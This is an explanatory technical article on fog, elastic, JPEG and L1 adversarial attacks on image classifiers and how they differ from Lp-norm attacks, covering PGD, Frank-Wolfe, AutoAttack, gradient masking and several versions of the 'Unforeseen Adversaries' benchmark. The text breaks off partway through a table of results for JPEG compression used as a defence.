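# Fog, elastic, JPEG and L1 attacks on image classifiers, and how they differ from Lp-norm attacks

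## What are Lp-norm attacks, and what is an unforeseen attack?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "black swan" or "espresso maker". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. The network takes the picture as a long list of numbers, computes a score (called a logit) for every label, and returns the label with the highest score. These networks do very well on ordinary photographs but surprisingly badly on photographs altered to fool them. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that the classifier gets it wrong even though its true label has not changed, such as a photograph of a swan that the classifier mislabels but a person still recognizes as a swan.

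Researchers need to limit what an attacker may do, since an unrestricted attacker could simply replace the image with a different one. They usually limit how much the pixel values may change, measured with an *Lp norm*, a kind of formula for the size of a list of numbers. In August 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues objected in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that real attackers have no reason to keep to this limit, or to the attacks a defence's designers had in mind. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), offered L1, L2-JPEG, elastic and fog attacks as a starting point for broader tests. The last three alter an image in ways that a limit on pixel changes describes poorly, while L1 is an ordinary Lp attack, included for a different reason.

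### Measuring the size of a change

A colour photograph stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Classifiers for ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An attack that directly alters pixels adds some amount to each value. The list of these amounts is the change, δ, and each of the three common norms reduces it to a single number in a different way.

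| Norm | How to compute it | Every value changed by 8 | One value changed by 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest single change | 8 | 255 |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of the squared changes | about 3,104 | 255 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | about 1.2 million | 255 |

Which of the two changes in the table is bigger depends on the norm. An L∞ limit of 8 allows an attacker to make the faint change across the whole picture but not to add the single bright dot, while an L1 limit of 1,000 allows the dot but not the faint change.

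The limit is the attack's *budget*, written ε. Papers give it on two scales. Some count pixel values from 0 to 255 and write an L∞ budget as 8, while others count from 0 to 1 and write 8/255. The difference is easier to miss with L2 budgets. The 2020 version of the *Unforeseen Adversaries* paper has L2 budgets as high as 4,800, and the 2023 version has one of 5, which would be 1,275 on the 0-to-255 scale.

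According to the 2023 version of that paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, Lp-norm attacks were originally meant to produce changes too small for people to notice. A tight cap on pixel changes is a simple way to do this. Nobody seems to have thought this cap fully captured which images look the same to people. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for later defences, used L∞ and left richer notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

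### Attacking with gradients, and training against the attack

The *perturbation set* contains every altered version of an image that a given attacker may produce. For an L∞ attacker with budget ε, it contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The classifier may get some of these images wrong. The set is too large to check every image, so the attacker searches it for one that makes the *loss*, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, as high as possible.

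An attacker with *white-box access* has the network itself and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. Kaufmann and colleagues allow full white-box access in their tests, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. They also require every defence to let the attacker compute gradients.

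The standard white-box method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Against an L∞ budget, one step of it is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L) )

where L is the loss, α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the information about whether each pixel value should go up or down. The operation Π, the projection, brings the result back to the nearest picture in the perturbation set. For L∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and for L2 it means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε. The attacker repeats the step some tens or hundreds of times. Both projections have simple closed formulas, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out, and that convenience probably did as much for the popularity of L∞ and L2 as any theory of human vision.

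There was also some evidence that PGD was about as good as a gradient attack could get. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss.

From there it is a short step to a defence. *Adversarial training* means training a classifier on attacked images, generated against its current state. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

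min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and S(x) for the perturbation set around x. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. At every training step, PGD attacks the current batch of images, and the network then learns from the attacked batch. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack. Against the strongest attacks the researchers tried, networks trained this way kept a robust accuracy above 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

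The procedure takes a lot of computation because each training step includes a whole attack. The 2020 version of the *Unforeseen Adversaries* paper used ten attack steps per batch for most attacks and thirty for elastic, and it ran its larger experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The formula covers only the images in S(x). If the loss is low everywhere in that set, no attack from it can succeed, which Mądry and colleagues call a guarantee. The training objective doesn't determine whether a network trained on L∞ changes will also classify a slightly warped photograph correctly.

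### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. If PGD fails to find an adversarial example, there may be none, or PGD may have missed it. In *gradient masking*, a model appears robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist.

Croce and Hein show how easily this can happen. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but it moves p so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel value and divided its scores by a constant. The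 same PGD attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy, *AutoAttack*, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the classifier's logits. The third, FAB, is also a white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients, so masking them does not stop it. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

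A later case shows how large the error can be. The 2023 version of the *Unforeseen Adversaries* paper tested DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 15.3% under PGD, but fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues applied AutoAttack's two PGD variants. The PGD figures already looked odd, because quadrupling the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%, as one would expect if the attack was stuck and could not use the larger budget. For a network trained against L∞ attacks, accuracy at 4/255 fell only from 38.9% under PGD to 33.8% under the stronger attacks.

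AutoAttack searches only Lp perturbation sets. Elastic, JPEG and fog attacks had no equally standard check when these papers appeared, and the papers' figures come from ordinary PGD with well-chosen step sizes. High robust accuracy against one of those attacks therefore deserves more suspicion than the same accuracy against L∞ attacks.

### The general form of an attack

PGD needs a gradient and a projection. It does not need the thing it adjusts to be a pixel. Kaufmann and colleagues use this to write all of their attacks in one form:

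x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

A is a function that takes the original image x and some adjustable numbers δ and produces the attacked image x′. An Lp attack is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ, where δ is the change to the pixels. In the other attacks, δ is a set of *latent variables*, parameters that the attack optimises in place of raw pixels. In the JPEG attack, they change the numbers that encode the picture in JPEG format. In the elastic attack, they set how far each point of the picture moves, and in the fog attack, they are inputs to the procedure that draws the fog. A has to be differentiable so that the gradient can pass from the loss back through the attacked image to δ. The attack then proceeds as before, moving δ a step along the gradient and projecting it back to within its budget.

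(Anyone who looks up the formula will find that the 2023 paper prints the search as a minimisation of the loss on the true label. That must be a slip, since it would make the attacker help the classifier.)

Gradients make the attacks much more effective. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced them with a random search of 1,000 tries per image, the classifier's average accuracy across the attacks was 74.1%, compared to 7.2% when using gradients.

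The phrase "non-Lp attack" is misleading on one point, because these attacks do use a norm. All nineteen attacks in the 2023 version cap their latent variables with either L∞ or L2, and the paper's list of settings gives the norm for each. They are "non-Lp" because the images they can produce are not the set of all images within some pixel distance of the original. A small warp can produce images that an L∞ attack with a small budget cannot, and vice versa. For example, a warp that shifts the edge between a black region and a white one sideways by a single pixel changes the values along the edge by 255, far beyond any usual L∞ budget. But no small warp could produce the faint grain that an L∞ attack spreads over a clear sky.

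Budgets for different attacks are therefore in different units, so their values can't be meaningfully compared. At medium strength in the 2023 version, ε is 0.5 for fog, 15 for snow and 4/255 for a plain L∞ attack.

A tight L∞ budget makes it fairly safe to assume that an attacked image keeps its true label. That assumption is less safe for attacks without a pixel limit. Fog, for example, can in principle hide the object completely, and then a misclassification should not count as an error. To check whether labels survive, Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label images attacked at medium strength with the eight core attacks in their benchmark. The raters chose the right class for 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of unaltered images. The one weak spot was Glitch, an attack that shifts colours within horizontal bars, for which the figure was only 80.2%.

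### What makes an attack unforeseen

An *unforeseen attack* is one that was not used in designing or training the defence being tested. Whether an attack is unforeseen therefore depends on the defence. For example, elastic warping is unforeseen for a network trained on L∞ changes, but not for one trained on elastic warping.

In practice, defenders have to commit to a defence before they know which attack they will face. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. OpenAI mentions specially made eyeglasses and stickers. To imitate this, the 2023 paper forbids a defence from using any attack in the test set. It measures the defence's accuracy on the worst image the attacker can find for each attack, then averages the results across attacks. A classifier that fails completely under one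 attack can therefore still score respectably if it does well on the rest, even though an opponent who can choose the attack could defeat it.

L1 makes sense on the 2019 list because an Lp attack can still be unforeseen. OpenAI noted that typical defence papers tested only against L∞ or L2, and that the two tests give very similar information about a network. It advised testing on distortions unlike those used in training, which can include an Lp norm that favours a different kind of change. OpenAI's post illustrates failed transfer with two Lp norms. Hardening a network against L∞ at first also improved its accuracy against L1, but with further hardening, accuracy against L1 fell while accuracy against L∞ stayed about the same. L1 therefore counts as unforeseen for a defence trained on L∞ or L2, but not for one trained on L1.

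### Three versions of one paper

Citations of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* may refer to any of three rather different versions. Daniel Kang and Yi Sun led the original work, partly at OpenAI, and it came out on 21 August 2019, a day before OpenAI's post. The paper's record dates the second version to 9 June 2020. The 2023 version lists Max Kaufmann first and has a new title, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*.

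| Version | Attacks | L1 | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Ten: L∞, L2, L1, JPEG under each of those three norms, elastic, fog, Gabor, snow | one of the four recommended | one of the four recommended |
| June 2020 | Six held out for testing: L1, JPEG, elastic, fog, Gabor, snow | held out | held out |
| 2023 | Nineteen non-Lp attacks, eight of them core: JPEG, elastic, wood, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixel, snow, Gabor | dropped | one of eleven extras |

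The benchmark has been called ImageNet-UA since its 2020 version, but the 2020 and 2023 versions use different sets of attacks. The 2020 version treated L∞ and L2 as the familiar attacks to train on and L1 as one of the unfamiliar ones. The 2023 version includes only non-Lp attacks, so it excludes L1. An attack may also have changed while keeping its name. For example, the 2019 recommendation for JPEG was an L2 limit on the encoded values, while the 2023 core attack uses an L∞ limit.

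Kaufmann and colleagues say they picked the eight core attacks for their diversity and their effectiveness on models of different sizes. The eleven extras, to which fog was demoted, are for fuller evaluations and for tuning a defence's settings. A developer who follows the 2023 rules may therefore tune a defence on fog before testing it on the core eight, and fog is then no longer an unforeseen attack for that defence.

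## How does an L1 attack change an image?

An L1 attack changes pixel values directly, and its budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Within that limit, an attacker can make large changes to a few values, small changes to many, or any mixture of the two.

### What the budget allows

The August 2019 version of the *Unforeseen Adversaries* paper used L1 budgets from 9,562.5 to 612,000 on ImageNet-100, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255. The largest budget lets an attacker change 2,400 of an image's 150,528 values (1.6%) across the full range, or change every value by about 4, as a weak L∞ attack does. The smallest allows only 37 full-range changes, or a change of 0.06 to every value.

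Few values in a photograph start at exactly 0 or 255, so most can't move the full distance, and the budget covers more of them. Croce and Hein (2021) calculated in *Mind the Box* that, in a random image with evenly spread values, the most efficient single step changes on average slightly more than twice as many values as the budget would cover if each moved the full distance. For a budget of 612,000, that would be about 4,800 values, or 3%.

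Changing a pixel value raises the loss by approximately the size of the change times the gradient at that value. Each unit of budget therefore raises the loss most when spent on the value with the largest gradient, until that value reaches 0 or 255 and the attacker has to move on to the next. This is why an L1 attack is usually pictured as a few bright dots on an otherwise unchanged photograph.

### The Frank-Wolfe attack

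The L1 attack on the 2019 list follows this reasoning almost literally. It first appeared in May 2019, when Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image. (Kang and colleagues picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the classifier return it, so their gradient shows how to make that label more likely.)
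2. Sort all the values by the size of their gradient.
3. Go back to the original image. Starting with the largest gradient, push each value to 0 or 255, whichever way its gradient points. When the budget can no longer cover a full push, spend what is left on the next value and leave the rest alone.
4. Average the result with the earlier rounds. In round t, the new image gets a weight of 1/t.

Here is one round on five grey pixels, already sorted by gradient, with a budget of 300.

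| Pixel | Original value | Gradient | Full push | Budget left afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | +0.9 | +55 | 245 | 255 |
| B | 90 | −0.7 | −90 | 155 | 0 |
| C | 30 | +0.5 | +225 | 0 | 185 |
| D | 120 | −0.2 | −120 | 0 | 120 |
| E | 250 | +0.1 | +5 | 0 | 250 |

Pixel C would need 225 to reach white, but only 155 remains, so it stops at 185. D and E keep their original values.

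If this is the first round, the new image has a weight of 1 and replaces the starting point. Suppose that in the second round D has the largest gradient, followed by C, with both still pointing the same way. D drops to 0, which uses 120 of the budget, and C gets the remaining 180 and rises to 210. Averaging the images from the two rounds gives 227.5, 45, 197.5, 60 and 250. The changes still add up to 300. An average of images within the budget is also within the budget, so this method needs no projection.

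The averaging also softens the dots. After fifty rounds, the output is the plain average of fifty images, so a value that the attack pushed in only one of them moves a fiftieth of the way. Only values with large gradients round after round end up near black or white. Kang and colleagues used fifty rounds per image in testing, and the August paper raised the number to 200.

### Why projection is awkward

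Kang and colleagues chose Frank-Wolfe to avoid the projection step of PGD. An attacked image must satisfy both the L1 budget and the 0-to-255 pixel range, and each limit is easy to enforce alone. To get back within the L1 budget, the attacker reduces every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total fits. To get back within the pixel range, the attacker clips the pixel values. However, doing one and then the other wastes some of the L1 budget.

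Suppose the budget is 100 and a gradient step proposes raising two values by 100 each. One starts at 250 and can rise by only 5, while the other starts at 100. Reducing both changes equally gives 50 and 50, and clipping then cuts the first to 5. This leaves a total change of 55, with almost half the budget unused. The nearest image that satisfies both limits has changes of 5 and 95.

Croce and Hein prove that the shortcut never lands farther from the original than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions it lands strictly closer. In that case, the attack cannot reach part of the perturbation set. The problem matters most for L1 because its budgets are so large. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a common L1 budget is 12, compared with 0.5 for L2.

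PGD's second difficulty with L1 is that the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient, whereas the steepest L∞ step changes every value. A 100-step PGD attack under L1 could therefore alter at most 100 values. Three other attacks avoid one or both of these difficulties.

**EAD**, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced, has no fixed budget. It looks for an image x′ that minimizes

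c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where f measures how far the classifier is from returning the label the attacker wants, and c and β set the balance between the terms. After each gradient step, EAD shrinks every change by β and resets any change smaller than β to zero, which is what keeps the number of altered values down. With β at zero, the formula becomes the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known L2 method. EAD is slow because it has to search for a good value of c, typically by running the whole attack nine times. To use it with a budget, researchers discard the results that exceed the budget.

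*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduces **SLIDE**, a version of PGD fast enough for adversarial training. At each step, SLIDE changes a fixed share of the values, those with the largest gradients, all by the same amount. It skips values already at their limit if the step would push them past it. It then projects onto the L1 budget and handles the pixel range only approximately.

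**APGD-L1**, from Croce and Hein, uses the exact projection, which they show takes essentially no longer than the ordinary L1 one. Its first steps change 20% of the image's values, and later steps change fewer, depending on how many values differ from the original in the best image so far. Its strongest form uses three times the real budget for the first 30% of its steps and twice the budget for the next 30%, then shrinks the result to fit the real budget.

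The Frank-Wolfe attack seems to be the weakest of the newer methods. Kang and colleagues called it "more principled" than EAD, and the August paper described both EAD and SLIDE as relying on heuristics. But when Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE and Frank-Wolfe for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, SLIDE reached a much higher loss. They suspect the cause is Frank-Wolfe's 1/t weighting, which lets the first few steps dominate and makes it easy for the attack to get stuck. The greedy update is probably not the cause, since Croce and Hein later derived the same update as the best possible single step. If the gap is similar on ImageNet-100, the L1 figures in the 2019 papers somewhat overstate the classifiers' robustness.

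Croce and Hein compared EAD, SLIDE and APGD-L1 on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, using an L1 budget of 12 and 100 steps (nine times as many for EAD). APGD-L1 was the strongest attack on all but one network. For example, an L2-trained network kept an accuracy of 37.7% under EAD, 32.3% under SLIDE and 27.1% under APGD-L1. The exception was a network with heavy gradient masking, where the black-box Square Attack did far better than any gradient method. They therefore combined several attacks into an L1 version of AutoAttack. One published defence had reported 81.2% accuracy against L1 attacks, but it kept 15.1% when Croce and Hein retrained it from its original code and tested it.

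The number of values changed per step also matters when the attack is used to generate training images. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained on SLIDE with a fixed share of values didn't become robust to L1 attacks in general, so they varied the share at random between 0.5% and 20%. Croce and Hein had similar trouble with standard L1 versions of PGD, and guess that the number of values these attacks change varies too little between images.

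### An early L1 attack on an L∞-trained network

L1 attacks had already exposed a weakness in a well-known defence before any of the 2019 work. Mądry's group had released its L∞-trained MNIST network as a public challenge, allowing attackers to change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, ignored that limit. They used EAD to make images that fooled three undefended networks at once, then tested those images on the defended network without using its gradients.

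In a test on 1,000 digits, one setting of EAD fooled the defended network 94.5% of the time. The changes to each image added up to 34 on average, about as much as turning 34 of the 784 pixels from black to white. PGD, also run on the undefended networks, reached 99.9%, but only with an L∞ budget of 0.8 and a total change of about 270. When Sharma and Chen aimed for a particular wrong label, EAD succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for PGD, and made about half the total change.

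Sharma and Chen concluded that L∞ should not be the only measure of how visible a change is. That seems right, but their result is weaker evidence against the defence than it might appear. The largest change to a pixel in a typical EAD image was close to 1, more than three times what the network was trained to withstand. Tramèr and Boneh call it somewhat unfair to describe this as overfitting, since the network worked as designed.

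They also explain why borrowing images from other networks worked so well. The defended network's first layer had learned to react strongly only when a pixel rose above thresholds of about 0.3 or 0.7. MNIST backgrounds are black, so most pixels sit below both thresholds, where the gradient barely indicates that a bigger change would matter. Their own L∞-trained version had 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but 15.0% under an L1 attack that ignores gradients. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, testing with SLIDE alone would make the network look far more robust to L1 attacks than it is.

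### Do L1 attacks need bright dots?

An L1 attack can add bright dots to an image, but it can also spread its changes widely. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) points out that the L1 version of AutoAttack finds widely spread changes that SLIDE misses. To limit the number of altered values directly, researchers use L0, which counts them.

In *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) measured how much the dots contribute. They kept the L1 budget fixed and also capped the change to any single value, using six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. They ran APGD-L1, SLIDE and a third attack, FMN-L1, which searches for the smallest successful change. They tested each attack on six ordinary networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for a total of 18 combinations of attack and network.

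For each combination, Shirian and colleagues picked the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. This cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 combinations. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success rate, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The 97% partly follows from the 95% rule, so the low caps are the more informative result. In one case, capping the change to each value at 4/255 lowered APGD-L1's success rate on an ImageNet network from 89.0% to 85.0%.

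A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image where the capped attack had succeeded, limiting it to the same total change that the capped attack had used. The table shows the medians for APGD-L1. The effective number of changed values is ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which equals n when an attack changes n values by equal amounts.

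| Network | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective number of values, uncapped | Effective number of values, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78 | 16 | 37 | 90 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 117 | 4 | 215 | 1,770 |

When nothing caps the change to each value, L1 attacks fit the usual description, and on ImageNet most of the change falls on a few hundred of the 150,528 values. But against ordinary networks, they succeed almost as often with a faint change spread over several times as many values. The attack has to spread the change during its search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped the changes in finished CIFAR-10 images to a cap of 16/255, APGD-L1's success rate fell to 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the attack worked under the cap from the start. For FMN-L1, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%.

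The result may not hold for much stronger attacks, because the ImageNet budget was only 5,100 on the 0-to-255 scale, about half the smallest budget in the 2019 papers. The uncapped search must also have missed many adversarial examples. On one ImageNet network, APGD-L1 succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though every capped image is also allowed without the cap. More computing time didn't change the basic result on CIFAR-10, where capped APGD-L1 with five restarts still kept 95.8% of its uncapped success. The capped ImageNet images were closer to the originals on two automatic measures of how different images look to people, but nobody tested this on actual viewers.

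Results on adversarially trained networks were more mixed. On a network trained against L1 attacks, APGD-L1 still met the 95% rule with a cap of 32/255. On a network trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together, it needed a looser cap of 64/255. On two L∞-trained networks, it failed the rule at every cap. This makes sense if L∞ training makes a network robust to small changes everywhere, because a cap then removes the large changes that were absent from training. SLIDE fits this explanation less well, since it met the rule at 4/255 on the L∞-trained ImageNet network. But its capped runs also used a better projection than its uncapped ones, which could partly hide how much the cap weakened the attack.

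Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found roughly the reverse. They trained networks against attacks using norms chosen at random between L1 and L2, so the training included concentrated changes. Attacks close to L1 then had to alter almost the whole image to succeed. This may partly reflect larger budgets, because they raised each budget until accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. Still, both studies suggest that the network's training, as well as the norm, affects how concentrated a successful L1 attack is.

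## How does the JPEG attack change an image?

The JPEG attack changes the numbers that a JPEG file would store for the image, then decodes them into pixels. Each number controls a pattern that fills a small square of the image, so the attack leaves faint ripples and blocky patches, whereas an L1 attack might leave dots.

### How JPEG encodes a picture

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, describe the steps that matter to an attacker:

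1. Convert each pixel from red, green and blue to one brightness value and two colour values. The brightness is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.
2. Average the colour values over each 2 × 2 group of pixels, because people see less fine detail in colour than in brightness. This halves the total number of values.
3. Cut the brightness channel and both colour channels into blocks of 8 × 8 values.
4. Apply the *discrete cosine transform* (DCT) to each block. This rewrites its 64 values as 64 coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern.
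5. Divide each coefficient by the matching entry in a *quantisation table*, and round the result to the nearest whole number.

A decoder multiplies each rounded value by its table entry and reverses the other steps. The table has larger entries for finer patterns, so rounding removes more of them. At quality 50, the entries for brightness range from 10 to 121. A coefficient of 37 with a table entry of 10 becomes 3.7, rounds to 4 and is decoded as 40. With an entry of 99, it becomes 0.37 and rounds to 0, so it is lost. Quality 25 doubles every entry, and quality 75 halves it.

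The DCT of a block B is

C(u, v) = ¼ α(u) α(v) Σ B(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where the sum runs over the 64 positions (x, y), and u and v count the half-waves that fit across the block in each direction. The factor α is 1/√2 for 0 and 1 for anything else. (Anyone copying the formulas from Shin and Song's appendix should correct two misprints. It gives α as 0 where it should be 1, and one brightness table entry as 10 where the standard table has 101.)

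With this scaling, the DCT is *orthonormal*, which means it preserves L2 length. Changing any one coefficient by c therefore changes the block's 64 values by an L2 distance of exactly c. Changing the constant coefficient, C(0, 0), by c shifts all 64 values by c/8. Changing any other coefficient adds a cosine pattern to the block. The table shows what happens when c is 80.

| Coefficient | Pattern in the block | Largest change (L∞) | L2 | L1 |
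|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(0, 0) | even brightening | 10 | 80 | 640 |
| C(1, 0) | slope from +13.9 to −13.9 | 13.9 | 80 | 580 |
| C(7, 7) | fine, uneven checkerboard | 19.2 | 80 | 525 |

### Attacking the coefficients

The August 2019 version of the *Unforeseen Adversaries* paper limits the attack by

‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖ₚ ≤ ε

where JPEG(x) stands for the image's coefficients before rounding, and p is 1, 2 or ∞. The attacker encodes the image, adds a change δ to the coefficients, rounds them and decodes the result. PGD then adjusts δ as usual, with the gradient running back through the decoder.

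The paper calls the encoding before rounding a "lossy linear transformation". The loss must come from averaging the colours, because the other steps before rounding can all be reversed. Many pictures therefore share the same coefficients, so the paper uses a *right inverse*, a decoder that returns one of them. The simplest right inverse gives all four pixels in a group the same colour value. With such a decoder, the picture loses some fine colour detail even if the attacker changes nothing.

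Rounding is a bigger obstacle. A tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded number the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shin and Song replaced rounding with

round(x) + (x − round(x))³

which stays within 0.125 of the true rounded value but has a usable slope. For example, 3.7 becomes 3.973, and the slope there is 0.27. The slope reaches 0.75 halfway between two whole numbers but falls to zero at the whole numbers themselves. Coefficients near zero, which are common among the fine patterns, therefore give the attacker very little guidance.

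*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) handles rounding with an older method, the straight-through estimator. It rounds exactly when computing the image, but treats rounding as having no effect when computing the gradient, so the slope is 1 everywhere. *MetaCloak-JPEG* alters personal photographs so that people can't easily use them to train a deepfake generator, and the alteration has to survive compression. Differentiable JPEG is now a standard tool. Kornia's *Codec*, part of a software library for computer vision, passes gradients to the image, the quality setting and the quantisation tables.

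### What the budget measures

The budgets are hard to interpret without knowing whether ε applies before or after dividing by the quantisation table. The code that Kang, Sun and colleagues released with the 2019 paper lists L∞-JPEG budgets from 0.0625 to 2 for ImageNet-100, and the best accuracy that any network trained against the attack reached at each budget. The best accuracy at a budget of 2 was 1.1%.

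The budget ε is probably measured in steps of the quantisation table, so the same ε allows much larger changes to fine patterns than to coarse ones. If ε instead applied to undivided coefficients on the 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 2 would allow a pixel change with an L2 length of at most about 1,700, even after conversion back to red, green and blue. Networks trained against ordinary L2 attacks kept up to 59.1% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2,400, so an attack confined to a smaller distance should not have reduced accuracy to 1.1%.

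A budget of 0.0625 can still have an effect, even though rounding removes most changes that small. A coefficient of 3.46 rounds to 3, but adding 0.0625 makes it 3.5225, which rounds to 4. If the fractional parts were evenly spread, about one coefficient in eight would be close enough to a halfway point to round differently after a change of this size.

The three norms work on coefficients as they do on pixels, so an L1-JPEG attacker can use the whole budget on a few patterns in a few blocks. The August 2019 paper found L1-JPEG and L2-JPEG similar and left L1-JPEG out of its main comparisons. But L1-JPEG should be the stronger attack at the largest budgets, which are 131,072 for L1-JPEG and 256 for L2-JPEG. A change with an L2 length of 256 has an L1 length of at most 256 × √150,528, or about 99,300, so the L1 attacker can make every change the L2 attacker can, and many more. Yet the best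 accuracy was 41.8% for networks trained and tested against L1-JPEG, compared with 3.4% for L2-JPEG. These are different networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the L1 search probably missed many adversarial examples.

The attack also differs from heavy compression. In the August 2019 tests, training against stronger JPEG attacks made networks more robust to those attacks but less accurate on ordinary compressed photographs, though still more accurate on them than an undefended network. The paper suggests that adversarial training had reduced the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, and that ordinary compression was too mild for the added robustness to offset that loss.

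### Why L2 training should help

Because the DCT preserves L2 length, it is possible to work out what the perturbation set looks like in pixels. Take the brightness channel alone and ignore rounding. Let dₖ be the change along wave pattern k, measured in pixels by its L2 length, and let qₖ be the table entry for that pattern. An L2-JPEG budget then allows every change for which

Σ (dₖ / qₖ)² ≤ ε²

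This set is an ellipsoid because the table entries differ; if they were all equal, it would be an L2 ball. It extends a distance of εqₖ along pattern k. At quality 50, that distance ranges from 10ε along the pattern with the smallest entry to 121ε along the pattern with the largest. The ellipsoid therefore contains an L2 ball of radius 10ε and fits inside one of radius 121ε.

L2-JPEG is therefore "non-Lp" only in a fairly weak sense, since it is close to an L2 attack that allows larger changes to fine patterns. L2 training should protect against it quite well, and should fail first on the fine patterns, where the ellipsoid extends farthest beyond the training budget. The 2019 results seem to fit this. The August paper recommended four attacks and singled out elastic and fog, but not JPEG, as giving scores that correlate little with those for Lp attacks.

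The case for L2 training is less clear-cut for L∞-JPEG, the version among the eight core attacks of 2023. This attack limits the change to each wave pattern's coefficient, whereas an ordinary L∞ attack limits the change to each pixel. If each coefficient may change by up to c, ignoring the table, changing the constant coefficient alone moves every pixel by c/8. But if all 64 coefficients change so that their waves peak at the same pixel, that pixel moves by about 7c. Training with a tight cap on each pixel excludes such peaks, whereas L2 training includes them. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, an L2-trained ResNet-50 had 39.7% accuracy under this attack, compared with 6.9% for an L∞-trained one.

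### JPEG compression as a defence

Shin and Song were trying to defeat a defence that compresses every image before classifying it. Several earlier papers had proposed this defence to remove the fine, noisy patterns that adversarial changes often contain. It takes little computation and needs no retraining, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. In Shin and Song's test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compression at quality 25 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 70.7% to 60.2%.

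The earlier papers had not tested attackers who knew about the compression. Shin and Song put their differentiable JPEG in front of the classifier and attacked the two together, using ten gradient steps and an ordinary L∞ budget. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at a budget of 3/255.

| Attack prepared for | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no compression | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
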